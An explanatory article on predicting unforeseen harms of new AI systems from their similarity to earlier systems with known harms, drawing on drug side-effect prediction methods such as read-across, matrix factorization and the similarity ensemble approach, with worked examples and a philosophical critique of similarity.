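# Predicting unforeseen harms of AI systems from similarity to known harms

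## How a known harm can point to an unseen one

Similarity-based harm prediction is a way to identify harms a new AI system might cause before anyone has seen them. An analyst finds older systems that resemble the new one, identifies the harms they caused, and treats those as possible harms of the new system. Pharmacologists and toxicologists have long reasoned this way, estimating a new compound's unwanted effects from the known effects of compounds with a similar structure. The practice is newer and mostly informal for AI systems, though *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) treats whether a past incident "transfers" to a new product as a ranking task for software.

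Philosophers call this kind of inference an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes it as starting from known similarities between a source and a target, and concluding that the target also has some further feature of the source, or a similar one. Applied to AI, if system A has features F and caused harm H, and a new system N shares most of F, then N may cause H. A is the *reference system*, the earlier and better-known one. True premises don't guarantee that N will cause H, and people who argue this way can use "may" to mean either that H is now more probable for N or only that H is worth investigating.

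In the encyclopedia's example from pharmacology, Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds in 1934, similar in structure to morphine, for their effect on spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which observers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects too, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually humans showed that it was an effective painkiller. The resemblance gave him only a hypothesis, which he still had to test. Pain relief is a wanted effect, but the same reasoning applies to unwanted ones.

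### Harms, hazards and incidents

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), proposes defining an AI *incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. *Harm* covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI *hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. Hazards include near misses. A hazard can also lie in a system's design, its training or the setting in which people use it, which matters for prediction because a second system can share any of these.

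The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, counts a near-harm as an incident, while *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed a separate tier of "issues" for mere risks of harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the AIAAIC repository instead defines an incident in terms of a triggering event that becomes public. If a driverless car stops a hand's breadth from a cyclist, the OECD classes the event as a hazard, but the AI Incident Database classes it as an incident. The wider definition suits prediction better because a near miss is also evidence of what a system can do. In this sense, an incident is a recorded event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly caused it. An *adverse effect* is an unintended harm that a drug, a device or an AI system causes in use.

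A *feature* is a recorded property of a system, such as its model type, its users or its deployment setting. A *similarity measure* is a rule that turns two systems' lists of features into a number for how alike the systems are. Predictions from similarity depend on the *similarity principle*, the assumption that things with similar recorded features have similar effects. *In silico toxicology* applies this principle to chemicals, stating that similar structures will have similar biological activity.

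Predicting a harm means using evidence from other systems to anticipate H before anyone has reported it for N. Early detection happens later, when people are already using N and reports of trouble are arriving. An analyst searches those reports for a *signal*, a pattern that suggests, without proving, that the product causes the effect. Detection has better evidence, but often only after somebody has been hurt. The two are easy to confuse when researchers test a method, because they can hide some entries in a finished table of harms and see whether the method restores them, which is easier than real prediction. A *temporal holdout* is a stricter test, in which researchers build the method on data up to some date and check its output against what people reported afterwards.

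### A worked example

This invented example has a new system, N, and three reference systems, A, B and C. N is a health chatbot. It is a language model (a), is open to the public (b), answers health questions (c), remembers earlier conversations (d) and books appointments (e). System A is an older health chatbot that shares features a to d but recommends doses of medicine (f) instead of booking appointments. System B is a shopping assistant. It is a language model (a), is open to the public (b), reads images (g) and works for shops (h). System C is a shelf camera that reads images (g), works for shops (h) and counts stock (i). The harm, H, is that someone takes a dangerous dose.

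The Jaccard similarity of two systems is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. N shares four features out of six with A, two out of seven with B, and none with C.

| System | Features | Similarity to N | Record of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | a, b, c, d, e | – | not yet used |
| A | a, b, c, d, f | 2/3 | caused H |
| B | a, b, g, h | 2/7 | none |
| C | g, h, i | 0 | none |

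A simple prediction for N is the average of the three records, weighted by similarity. Write $s_i$ for the similarity of reference system $i$ to N, and let $y_i$ be 1 if system $i$ has a record of H and 0 if it has none:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, y_i}{\sum_i s_i} = \frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{2}{7}\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 0}{\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{2}{7}+0} = 0.7$$

The 0.7 is the share of N's total similarity that belongs to systems with a record of H, not a 70% chance that N will harm someone. If the analyst had never heard of B, the share would be 1.

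Now suppose that f causes H, meaning that people take dangerous doses because A recommends doses. N does not recommend doses, but the score is still 0.7, which is misleading. Chemists call the extreme case of this an *activity cliff*, in which two nearly identical compounds have very different effects. The term can be extended to a pair of AI systems.

The score can also be too low. A hypothetical pharmacy machine M recommends doses (f), counts stock (i) and prints labels (j). Its similarity is 1/7 to A and 1/5 to C, so its score is 5/12, or about 0.42. M therefore ranks well below N, even though M carries the cause of the harm and N lacks it.

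The analyst could have foreseen this problem with a little more reasoning. If B and C really are harmless, and a single feature causes A's harm, that feature must be one that A has and they lack: c, d or f. N has two of those three. A's record is relevant to N only if N has the feature responsible, but the similarity score is the same whichever feature that is.

### Nearest neighbours and matrix completion

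The calculation above is a *nearest-neighbour* method. Such methods find the items most similar to a new one that have a record, and use those records to make a prediction, usually giving closer items more weight. Toxicologists call this read-across. The United States Environmental Protection Agency offers an automated version, GenRA, in its public chemicals dashboard. *Sourcing data on chemical properties and hazard data* describes how GenRA finds analogues for a substance with little data and predicts toxic effects from animal studies on those analogues. *Implementing In Vitro Bioactivity Data to Modernize Priority Setting of Chemical Inventories* explains that GenRA weights the analogues' values by similarity. That study measured similarity with the Tanimoto coefficient, which is the same as Jaccard similarity for yes-or-no features. A nearest-neighbour method needs only the new item's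 features, not a record of its harms. Anyone can also look up which neighbours produced the prediction and dispute them.

*Matrix completion* fills in the blanks in a table that has a row for every system and a column for every harm. Some cells hold known values, but most are blank. The usual technique, matrix factorization, is also used to predict how people will rate films. It gives each row and each column a short list of numbers, with all the lists the same length. To estimate a cell, it multiplies the matching numbers in that cell's row and column lists and adds up the products. It adjusts the numbers until the estimates come close to all the known values, then estimates the blank cells the same way. In the notation of *A neighborhood-regularization method leveraging multiview data*, this is $R \approx UV$, where $R$ is the full table and the smaller tables $U$ and $V$ hold the row and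 column lists.

A simple version of the method uses one hidden number per row and column. Suppose analysts grade how often each harm occurs, from 1 (very rare) to 5 (very frequent), and system A has a 4 for dangerous doses and a 2 for leaks of personal data. If A's hidden number is 2, the dose column's is 2 and the leak column's is 1, the products match both grades. System N has been in use for a month and has a 1 for leaks but no grade for doses. Its hidden number must then be 1, so its predicted grade for doses is 1 × 2 = 2. The method needs no information about what kind of systems these are, because the two-to-one ratio between doses and leaks comes from the known cells.

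Real tables have many more hidden numbers, and these need not correspond to anything a person could name, so the result is harder to contest than a list of neighbours. Factorization on its own also can't predict harms before a system is released, because a system that nobody has used has an empty row, with no known cells from which to estimate its hidden numbers. Once the first harms have been recorded, it can suggest which others to expect. To use it earlier, the analyst has to bring in recorded features again, and so rely on the similarity principle.

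### What an empty cell means

In both families, much depends on how the analyst treats blanks. A blank means only that nobody has recorded the harm, and nobody may have looked for it.

Tables of drug side effects can be mostly blank. *Predicting the frequencies of drug side effects* used a table of 759 drugs and 994 side effects, which has about 754,000 cells. The researchers knew the frequency for 37,441 of them, about 5%, and filled the rest with zeros. The known values averaged 3.52 on a scale from 1 to 5, which leans towards frequent effects. The researchers attribute this to clinical trials being poor at finding rare ones. Rare effects are therefore the most likely to be missing, so the blanks are not a random sample of the table.

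A zero can also come from a cut-off. *Predicting the side effects of drugs using matrix factorization* used spontaneous reports from patients, doctors and companies, setting a cell to 1 if the number of reports reached a chosen threshold and to 0 otherwise. With a threshold of five, for example, a drug with four reports of liver failure has a zero for liver failure. The neighborhood-regularization study cited above is more explicit about what its zeros mean. It treats them as unknown and assumes, perhaps wrongly, that their true scores scatter around some average value, with a separate setting for how strongly this assumption affects the result.

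For AI systems the records are probably worse. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe four basic problems with counting incidents, one of which is treating sparse or missing data as absence of harm. They point out that databases that rely on news reports catch only a fraction of the harms and favour sudden, dramatic events in English-language coverage over slow, diffuse damage. A raw count also combines how readily people report a harm, how many people use the system and how often the harm happens per use. So an obscure chatbot may have a blank row when a famous one with the same faults has a full row, and any new system that resembles the obscure one will look safe.

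In the worked example, "none" for B meant only that no harm had been recorded, but the calculation treated it as zero. If there is a probability $p$ that B has caused H without anyone recording it, the expected score for N becomes $0.7 + 0.3p$, which is between 0.7 and 1. The missing information affects the reasoning about causes more. Features a and b were ruled out because B has both and was assumed to be harmless. If nobody ever checked B, a and b could still be causes.

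### How far a prediction reaches

A prediction from neighbours becomes less reliable as the neighbours become less similar to the new case. A method's *applicability domain* is the range of cases close enough to those already observed for people to trust its output. Outside that range, the method supports no prediction, which is different from predicting safety.

Toxicologists can use data to draw this boundary. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals* describes a test by Luechtefeld and colleagues on skin sensitisation, a chemical's tendency to cause allergic skin reactions. For each of 3,024 chemicals, they found the most similar chemical that had test data and checked whether the two had the same result. They then repeated the comparison, raising the minimum similarity each time.

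| Minimum similarity | Chemicals with a close enough neighbour | Same result |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2,288 | 80% |
| 85% | 1,738 | 84% |
| 90% | 1,189 | 85% |
| 95% | 525 | 92% |

The strictest rule gives the best agreement but leaves more than four fifths of the chemicals without a prediction, and even under that rule about one neighbour in twelve had the opposite result. The percentages would be more informative alongside the agreement rate for chemicals paired at random, since most pairs agree on a rare effect simply because neither chemical has it. Still, agreement never falls as similarity rises, which is consistent with the similarity principle and gives users some basis for choosing how strict a rule to use.

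N in the worked example gets no prediction even under the loosest of these rules, because its nearest neighbour, A, is only 67% similar. This matters little, since a threshold set for chemical fingerprints doesn't apply to a list of nine invented features. The threshold has to come from a test on the same kind of items with the same features, and that test needs many systems whose harms people have checked.

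### Whether likeness can support a prediction at all

Somebody chose the nine features that the similarity measure uses. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Nelson Goodman (1972) argued that this kind of choice determines whether two things count as similar. Anything is like anything else in some way, so calling two things similar is empty until someone specifies in what respect. The word "similar" then becomes superfluous, because saying that A and M are alike in recommending doses just means that both recommend doses.

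He argues that counting shared properties does not help, and gives a proof. It treats a property as a class of things, so that having the property means belonging to the class. In a universe of $n$ things, any two belong together to exactly $2^{n-2}$ classes, because each of the other $n-2$ things can be in or out. If the universe contains only N, A, B and C, every pair shares four properties, even N, the health chatbot, and C, the shelf camera. Each system has eight properties, so any two have twelve between them and a Jaccard similarity of 4/12. Similarity therefore adds nothing to the prediction when all properties count equally, and the score for N drops from 0.7 to 1/3, which is just the proportion of reference systems with a record of H.

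An obvious answer is that people count only the important properties. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson discusses a close relative of this proof, Satosi Watanabe's "theorem of the ugly duckling". One way out he considers is a sparse conception of properties, on which not every class of things marks a real property. Goodman anticipated the appeal to importance and replied that importance is "a highly volatile matter". In his example, two glasses hold a colourless liquid and a third holds a bright red one, so the first two look most alike. But the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye, so colour is the wrong feature for a thirsty person to go by.

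The worked example has the same weakness. If the analyst's form had no boxes for booking appointments and recommending doses, N and A would both be recorded as a, b, c, d, and their similarity would be 1, the maximum. The comparison would omit the feature that causes the harm, yet the prediction would look better founded.

Goodman's argument is right about bare similarity, but one reply is to say which features matter and why, as the philosopher Mary Hesse did in 1966. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she required that the shared features be causally related, in the source, to the feature that the argument carries over to the target. She also rejected analogies in which an essential property or causal relation of the source is known not to hold in the target. For instance, an analogy with flowing fluid had guided the theory of heat conduction. On Hesse's view, this analogy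 became unacceptable once physicists found that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

In 2010, Paul Bartha loosened this into two conditions. The first, *prior association*, requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the further feature. This connection may be causal, but in mathematics it can be a proof. The second, *potential for generalization*, requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it.

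This settles the worked example, which the score could not do. If f causes H, the argument from A fails because N lacks f, however many other features the two share. If c causes H, because people act on confident answers to health questions, the argument holds, since N also has c. Even when the argument fails, N might cause the same harm in another way, but A's record is no longer a reason to think so.

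Considering causes also corrects a flaw in similarity measures, which add credit for every match, even on features that work against the effect. The encyclopedia gives the example of microbes in Antarctica's frozen lakes, which some take as a reason to think there might be simple life on Mars. Present-day Mars is frozen too, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold works against life, so the earlier Mars was more likely to support it. Safeguards in AI systems similarly work against harm. If a system caused harm despite a content filter, a new system without the filter is less similar to it but more worrying.

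Toxicology offers some empirical support for this view. *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* reports that chemicals grouped by what they do in laboratory assays often agree in toxicity more reliably than chemicals grouped by structure alone. Assay results are closer to the causes of harm than a drawing of the molecule is. Schaumann's mice fit this pattern, since the curled tail was an effect of meperidine rather than a feature of its structure.

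Often, though, nobody knows the cause. Hesse's rule would then forbid the argument, and the encyclopedia cites Benjamin Franklin's work to argue that this is too strict. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. The laboratory fluid was also attracted by metal points, and he predicted that lightning would be too. He knew of no causal link between this property and the other twelve, only that they occurred together. He concluded, "Let the experiment be made", and an analyst who has a high score for N but doesn't know why A caused H can reasonably ask for an experiment too.

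## Side effects predicted from similar drugs

Pharmacologists have tested thousands of predictions made from similarity, so drugs offer the most evidence on how often such predictions come true. Much of this work concerns the proteins that drugs attach to. Most drugs act by attaching to a protein, called the drug's *target*, but many also attach to unintended proteins, called *off-targets*, and this causes many side effects. For instance, the body makes a substance from the appetite suppressant Fen-Phen that damages heart valves by activating a receptor called 5-HT2B. Fen-Phen left the market after numerous patients died.

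If chemists could tell from a molecule's structure which proteins it will attach to, they could look for side effects before anyone took the drug. But Fliri, Loging and colleagues wrote in *Biological spectra analysis* (2004) that no method could forecast the broad biological activity of medicines, even among molecules with similar structures.

### From a molecule to a fingerprint

To compare chemical structures by computer, researchers first represent each one as a list of features. A chemical *fingerprint* is one such list, written as a row of ones and zeros. Each position stands for a particular fragment and holds a 1 if the molecule contains it.

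A widely used type of fingerprint, ECFP_4, takes its fragments from the molecule itself. The program starts at each atom other than hydrogen and records what kind of atom it is. It then adds the atoms one bond away, then those two bonds away, recording a fragment each time. A formula turns each fragment into a number, which determines the position that is set to 1. There are far more possible fragments than positions, so different fragments sometimes share a position.

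For example, ethanol is a chain of three groups, CH₃–CH₂–OH, and propanol has one more CH₂ in the middle. If the program goes out only one bond, it finds eight different fragments in the two molecules.

| Fragment | Ethanol | Propanol |
|---|---|---|
| CH₃ | 1 | 1 |
| CH₂ | 1 | 1 |
| OH | 1 | 1 |
| CH₃ attached to CH₂ | 1 | 1 |
| OH attached to CH₂ | 1 | 1 |
| CH₂ between CH₃ and OH | 1 | 0 |
| CH₂ between CH₃ and CH₂ | 0 | 1 |
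| CH₂ between CH₂ and OH | 0 | 1 |

Chemists usually compare two fingerprints with the Tanimoto coefficient, also called Jaccard similarity. Ethanol and propanol share five of the eight fragments, so their coefficient is 5/8, or 0.625.

The similarity depends on how many bonds out from each atom the program looks. When it looks two bonds out, it finds a fragment in propanol that ethanol is too small to contain, so the similarity falls. This kind of fingerprint also ignores three-dimensional shape, so two mirror-image molecules can have identical fingerprints even if the body responds to them differently.

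### The similarity ensemble approach

The *similarity ensemble approach* (SEA), which Keiser and colleagues developed in 2007, compares a new drug with every molecule known to attach to a given protein, whereas the nearest-neighbour method would look for the one known molecule most like the drug. The molecules that attach to a protein are its *ligands*, and chemists collect them in public databases such as ChEMBL.

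Wang, Liang and colleagues (2016), in *Improving chemical similarity ensemble approach in target prediction*, set out the steps. The program calculates the Tanimoto coefficient between the drug and each ligand, discards values below a threshold, and adds up the rest to get a raw score. A protein with many ligands would get a high raw score from almost any drug, so the program has to correct for this. The researchers score many randomly assembled sets of molecules to learn what chance alone produces. If $s$ is the number of comparisons, the mean raw score by chance is $\mu s$ and its standard deviation is $\phi s^{\eta}$, where the random sets supply the values of $\mu$, $\phi$ and $\eta$. The corrected score is

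$$Z = \frac{\text{raw score} - \mu s}{\phi s^{\eta}}$$

Suppose a protein has 200 known ligands, and 50 of them pass the threshold with an average similarity of 0.4 to the drug. The raw score is 20. If random molecules score 5 on average with a standard deviation of 2, then $Z$ is 7.5, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The last step converts $Z$ into an *E-value*, the number of matches at least this good that chance would be expected to produce in the whole search.

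The correction lets SEA find a match that comparing single pairs of molecules would miss. The heart drug aprindine has a Tanimoto coefficient of only 0.38 with even the most similar ligand of the histamine H1 receptor. But it loosely resembles so many of the receptor's ligands that its E-value was 5 × 10⁻²⁶, and a laboratory test confirmed that it binds to the receptor.

Goodman's objection applies here too, since somebody chose the fragments. Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice matters. They built SEA models on five kinds of fingerprint, using one release of ChEMBL, and tested them on 80,066 measured molecule-protein pairs that were new in the next release. Between 75% and 84% of the pairs that the five models predicted to be active were active, and the models found mostly the same ones. So the choice mattered fairly little among detailed descriptions. With two much coarser descriptions,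 only 45% and 48% of the pairs predicted to be active were active, which is about as good as guessing, since 46% of all the test pairs were active.

Despite the good results, the standard model, which used a fingerprint similar to ECFP, found only 38% of the active pairs. It also predicted tens of thousands of further pairs that nobody had measured, and the researchers say they probably underestimated its false alarms.

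### Predictions tested in the laboratory

*Predicting new molecular targets for known drugs* compared 3,665 drugs with hundreds of proteins in this way. Lounkine, Keiser and colleagues (2012) then used SEA to study side effects in *Large Scale Prediction and Testing of Drug Activity on Side-Effect Targets*. Their study covered 656 approved drugs and 73 proteins that the drug company Novartis already screened drugs against because the proteins were linked to side effects.

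SEA picked out 1,644 of the more than 47,000 possible pairs. The team set aside 403 that were already in ChEMBL, leaving 1,241 predictions. Commercial databases that SEA had not used confirmed 348 of these. The team tested 694 of the others in the laboratory, where 151 proved right, 478 wrong and 65 ambiguous. Of the 1,042 predictions checked, 499 were right, or 48%.

That 48% combines predictions confirmed by commercial databases with predictions confirmed in the laboratory. Predictions missing from the databases went on to the laboratory, so the databases could contribute only successes. Laboratory tests confirmed 151 of the 694 new pairs, or about 22%. The drugs in the study acted on an average of seven of the 73 proteins, so a pair picked at random would be right roughly one time in ten. The comparison is loose, because nobody had tested every drug on every protein, but it suggests that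 SEA did about twice as well as chance on new pairs.

SEA also did better than a plain nearest-neighbour rule, especially for drugs with no closely similar ligand. For fasudil, whose nearest relevant ligand had a similarity of 0.37, SEA predicted a single protein, and the prediction was correct. The nearest-neighbour rule, set to the same similarity, predicted nine proteins, of which three were correct. Above a similarity of 0.7, the two methods did about equally well.

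Lounkine and colleagues could examine SEA's missed predictions for only a few drugs. One was astemizole, which SEA had matched strongly to several receptors, but a separate filter removed those matches because the software had given the molecule the wrong electric charge. Another was promazine, whose similarity to the ligands of two histamine receptors fell just short of the cut-off. The team had used an early release of ChEMBL, and with a later one SEA would have found at least one of the two receptors. So SEA can miss a receptor because chemists have not yet recorded enough of its ligands.

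Attaching to a protein is not yet a side effect. To connect the two, the researchers counted how often drugs that act on a protein also have a given side effect, and compared this with chance. They called the ratio an enrichment factor:

$$\text{ef} = \frac{p}{A\,T/P}$$

Here $p$ is the number of times the protein and the side effect occur together, $A$ and $T$ are the totals for the side effect and the protein, and $P$ is the total number of pairs. For upper abdominal pain and COX-1, an enzyme that helps protect the stomach lining, $p$ was 45. The number expected by chance was 6,046 × 2,188 / 681,797, or about 19, so the factor was 2.3.

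SEA helped to explain the odd fact that chlorotrianisene, a synthetic oestrogen, causes stomach pain. It predicted that the drug blocks COX-1, as indomethacin and aspirin do, and laboratory tests confirmed this. COX-1 also helps blood to clot, so the team added the drug to blood from six volunteers. It reduced platelet clumping about as strongly as indomethacin did.

Doctors already knew about the stomach pain, though. SEA predicted the protein, which gave the team an explanation for the pain. The laboratory tests are strong evidence that similar structures reveal unknown binding, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted an unknown side effect, because that also requires a correct link between the protein and the symptom.

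### From shared side effects to shared proteins

In *Drug target identification using side-effect similarity* (2008), Campillos and colleagues used that link in reverse. If acting on the same protein gives two drugs similar side effects, then two drugs with similar side effects may act on the same protein. They compared 746 marketed drugs and found 1,018 pairs linked by their side effects. In 261 of these pairs, the drugs had dissimilar structures and treated different diseases, so a shared target would have been unexpected.

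The team tested 20 of the unexpected pairs in the laboratory and confirmed 13 of the implied targets. Nine of the drugs were then tested in cells and all nine were active, according to EMBL, the European molecular biology laboratory that reported the work. These were new findings, as in the SEA experiments, although 20 hand-picked pairs are a small sample.

Side effects therefore carry information about targets that the fingerprint lacks. But the commentator Zimmerman pointed out in the newsletter SciBX that the method works less well for a drug that has not been on the market long, because nobody fully knows its side effects. This is a serious limitation for predicting the harms of something new.

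In *Systematic identification of proteins that elicit drug side effects*, Kuhn, Al Banchaabouchi and colleagues (2013) studied 1,428 side effects and predicted that 732 of them are each caused mainly by a single protein. They found existing evidence for at least 137 of these predictions and confirmed one in mice. They predicted no such protein for the other side effects, about half of the total, so a method based on off-targets may well miss them.

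### Sorting reports of suspected harm

Structural similarity can also help after reports of side effects start to arrive. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects these reports in a database, which contains signals linking many drugs to rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue that can injure the kidneys and sometimes kills. Experts have to examine these signals one by one.

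In *Facilitating adverse drug event detection in pharmacovigilance databases using molecular structure similarity* (2011), Vilar and colleagues used fingerprints to compare each drug suspected of causing rhabdomyolysis with drugs already known to cause it. They gave priority to signals for the suspected drugs that were most similar to the known ones.

The group extended the idea to other harms and other kinds of similarity. In *Similarity-Based Modeling Applied to Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, Vilar, Ryan and colleagues (2014) re-ranked candidate signals for four adverse effects and improved the list's precision. In *3D Pharmacophoric Similarity improves Multi Adverse Drug Event Identification in Pharmacovigilance*, Vilar, Tatonetti and Hripcsak (2015) compared drugs' three-dimensional structures across many adverse effects at once and got an area under the ROC curve of 0.7. This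 area is the chance that a randomly chosen true case ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

In all of these studies, the signals came from patients who might already have been harmed, so the similarity score only helped to rank the signals. The score also tends to favour obvious candidates. *Enhancing Adverse Drug Event Detection in Electronic Health Records*, which applied the method to inflammation of the pancreas, acknowledges that the method is more likely to identify drugs that are pharmacologically similar to those already known to cause the condition. The drugs best known for causing rhabdomyolysis are statins, which lower cholesterol, and a pharmacologist would already suspect another statin. *Muscle toxicity reports in FAERS* (2026) lists anti-infective drugs, psychiatric drugs and corticosteroids among the other possible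 causes. A drug from one of those groups could easily rank low because it looks nothing like a statin.

### Hidden side effects and later ones

Researchers who predict side effects directly have mostly worked from tables of known ones. *Predicting the frequencies of drug side effects* completed its mostly blank table by matrix factorization, with ten hidden numbers for each drug and each side effect. Galeano and colleagues fitted them by minimising

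$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{known}}\left(R_{ij}-\hat R_{ij}\right)^2+\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{\text{blank}}\hat R_{ij}^2$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the recorded frequency of side effect $j$ for drug $i$ and $\hat R_{ij}$ is the estimate. The second sum pulls the estimates for blank cells towards zero. They set $\alpha$ to 0.05, so an error on a blank cell counts one twentieth as much as an error on a known one.

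The researchers first hid 10% of the known entries. The area under the ROC curve was high, at 0.932. But to decide whether a side effect was present, they chose a cut-off that caught 97% of the real ones and correctly rejected only 57% of the blank entries. If that rate holds for the whole table, the method would predict about 308,000 new side effects, or around 400 per drug, while the average drug in the table has 49 known ones. Some of the 400 could be real but unnoticed effects, but a doctor could do little with such a long list.

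The researchers then ran a harder test on side effects found only after the drugs went on sale. They left these out of the table and checked the scores their method gave the empty cells. The 9,387 later side effects listed in drug leaflets scored clearly higher than randomly chosen empty cells, and about the same as side effects known to be very rare. This doesn't confirm the predicted frequencies, since the later records show only that an effect occurs, not how often. *A neighborhood-regularization method leveraging multiview data* found a similar pattern for 8,678 later side effects of 664 drugs.

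This test gives better evidence than hiding entries at random, but it isn't a full temporal holdout, because the researchers separated trial results from later discoveries for each drug instead of choosing one date for all of them. A side effect discovered in 1990 could be "predicted" using trials that ended in 2010. *Machine learning prediction of side effects for drugs in clinical trials* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, found that trial results predict later discoveries poorly, partly because effects that rarely appear in trials tend to be common in the later reports.

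*Drug voyager* (Oh, Ahn and colleagues, 2017) compared drugs by the chains of genes and proteins through which they act. It predicted that drugs with similar chains would have each other's side effects, which gave 11,152 new predictions for 39 drugs, or about 286 per drug. When checked against separate data, the predictions matched associations drawn from FDA reports more often than expected by chance, with an odds ratio of 2.2. The odds ratio for Canadian reports was 1.6.

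The odds ratios are modest. About 11% of the possible pairs of drug and side effect in the Canadian comparison had been reported, and an odds ratio of 1.6 raises a 10% chance to about 15%. The researchers also chose the similarity cut-offs that gave the lowest p-value, which makes any result measured on the same records look stronger than it is. Checking predictions against a separate database doesn't guarantee that the side effects found there were discovered later. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of Side Effects Using Comprehensive Similarity Measures*, based their predictions on side effects recorded up to September 2017 and checked their new candidates against FDA reports from 2015 to 2017, so the two periods overlapped.

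Roberts-Nuttall, Jones and colleagues trained the most recent of these models on drugs' known protein targets and nearly three million British reports of suspected side effects, according to the University of Birmingham's *Machine‑learning framework could transform prediction of drug side effects* (2026). The model's area under the ROC curve reached 0.94 in the best cases. But it learned to predict which drugs and side effects are reported together unusually often, which can reflect what people choose to report. Fewer than 18% of these pairs also appeared in clinical-trial data. The university's account mentions no test on side effects discovered later.

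Daluwatte, Schotland and colleagues at the FDA came closest to testing whether a prediction made at approval would have come true, which is what a regulator would want to know. In *Predicting potential adverse events using safety data from marketed drugs* (2020), they took 54 drugs that had been on sale for four to nine years. They compared each with older drugs that act on at least one of the same proteins in the same way, using structure, shared targets and the older drugs' known harms. Their model predicted a harm if a large enough share of the older drugs were linked to it. They then checked the predictions against the warnings the FDA had added to the drugs' labels since approval.

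| Share of older drugs required | Added warnings that the model predicted | Predicted warnings that the FDA added |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 13% |
| 30% | 32% | 18% |
| 50% | 18% | 28% |
| 70% | 13% | 32% |
| 90% | 11% | 34% |

The researchers chose a cutoff of 70% to limit false alarms for reviewers. At that cutoff, about a third of the predicted warnings had come true, but the model missed 87% of the warnings the FDA added. Even the most permissive cutoff missed more than half. The test was retrospective, and predictions that had not come true after six years might still do so. But the results are much less encouraging than the areas under the curve, and the test is closer to how anyone would use such a model.

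The model did well on harms with a clear link to a protein, such as serotonin syndrome, a reaction to too much serotonin activity. It did badly on rhabdomyolysis and on QT prolongation, a delay in the heart's electrical recovery that can lead to a fatal irregular heartbeat. For both, typically none of its positive predictions were correct. Few of the 54 drugs caused either harm, so the result is uncertain, but both have forced well-known drugs off the market.

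### When near-identical drugs differ

Terfenadine, an antihistamine for hay fever, was withdrawn because of its effect on the heart. It blocks hERG, a channel that lets potassium out of heart cells so that they can recover after each beat. The body converts terfenadine into fexofenadine, which replaced it on the market. The two molecules are almost the same, but fexofenadine has an acid group where terfenadine has a methyl group. Both relieve hay fever, but fexofenadine barely affects hERG at ordinary doses and doesn't carry the same risk.

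Terfenadine and fexofenadine form an activity cliff for heart risk, but not for antihistamine action. A chemist who compared their molecular fingerprints would correctly expect fexofenadine to work as an antihistamine, but would also expect it to endanger the heart, which it doesn't. Rejecting it for that reason would have lost a safer medicine. The opposite mistake would have been worse, because if fexofenadine had come first, its good record would have made terfenadine look safe.

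Activity cliffs seem to be common enough to matter. In *Do structurally similar molecules have similar biological activity?*, Martin, Kofron and Traphagen (2002) used results from 115 screening assays to measure how often molecules similar to an active one were also active. Chemists commonly treated two molecules as near-duplicates if their similarity was 0.85 or more, but a molecule that similar to an active one had only a 30% chance of being active too.

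The skin-sensitisation test found higher agreement at the same minimum similarity, with 84% of chemicals having the same result as their nearest neighbour. The two studies tested different chemicals for different effects. The skin test also counted pairs in which both chemicals were harmless, while Martin and colleagues looked only at the neighbours of active molecules. When a harm is rare, a method can be right in nearly every case even if most of the harms it predicts don't occur.

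Structure also doesn't show how much of a drug reaches the body or how patients differ in their response to it. Chlorhexidine acted on 34 of the 54 proteins that Lounkine and colleagues tested it on, more than any other drug. It has fewer side effects than this would suggest because people use it on the skin and little enters the blood. Terfenadine was usually safe because the liver converted it quickly, and it was dangerous mainly when something slowed that conversion, such as the antifungal drug ketoconazole. The epilepsy drug carbamazepine is much more likely to cause a severe skin reaction in people with a particular gene variant. Daluwatte and colleagues note that this went unrecognised until decades after the drug was approved.

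### The right harm at the wrong rate

A prediction based on similar drugs can be right about the type of harm but wrong about how often it occurs. Rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, is a *class effect* of statins, meaning that all or most statins can cause it. When Bayer introduced a new statin, cerivastatin, in the late 1990s, anyone reasoning from the older ones would have correctly listed rhabdomyolysis as a possible harm. But cerivastatin caused it far more often than other statins did, and Bayer withdrew the drug in 2001 after reports of deaths.

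A table of yes-or-no entries can't show this difference, because cerivastatin and a much safer statin would both have a 1 for rhabdomyolysis. Predicting frequencies helps less than one might hope. On the five-point scale that Galeano and colleagues used, "rare" covers 1 patient in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and "infrequent" covers 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A tenfold difference in risk can therefore be a single step on the scale, and their method's predictions were often off by one step. "Very rare" has no lower limit, so a harm that affects 1 patient in 20,000 gets the same grade as one that affects 1 in 2 million.

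Comparing statins after harm has occurred does not help if the data start too late. *Data Mining of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System and Animal Experiments* (2025) included cerivastatin among eight statins but used reports from 2004 to 2016, years after the drug had left the market. To learn how dangerous cerivastatin was, researchers needed to know how many people took it and how many of them fell ill, and nobody could have had those numbers before it went on sale.

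## Drug-safety reporting applied to AI systems

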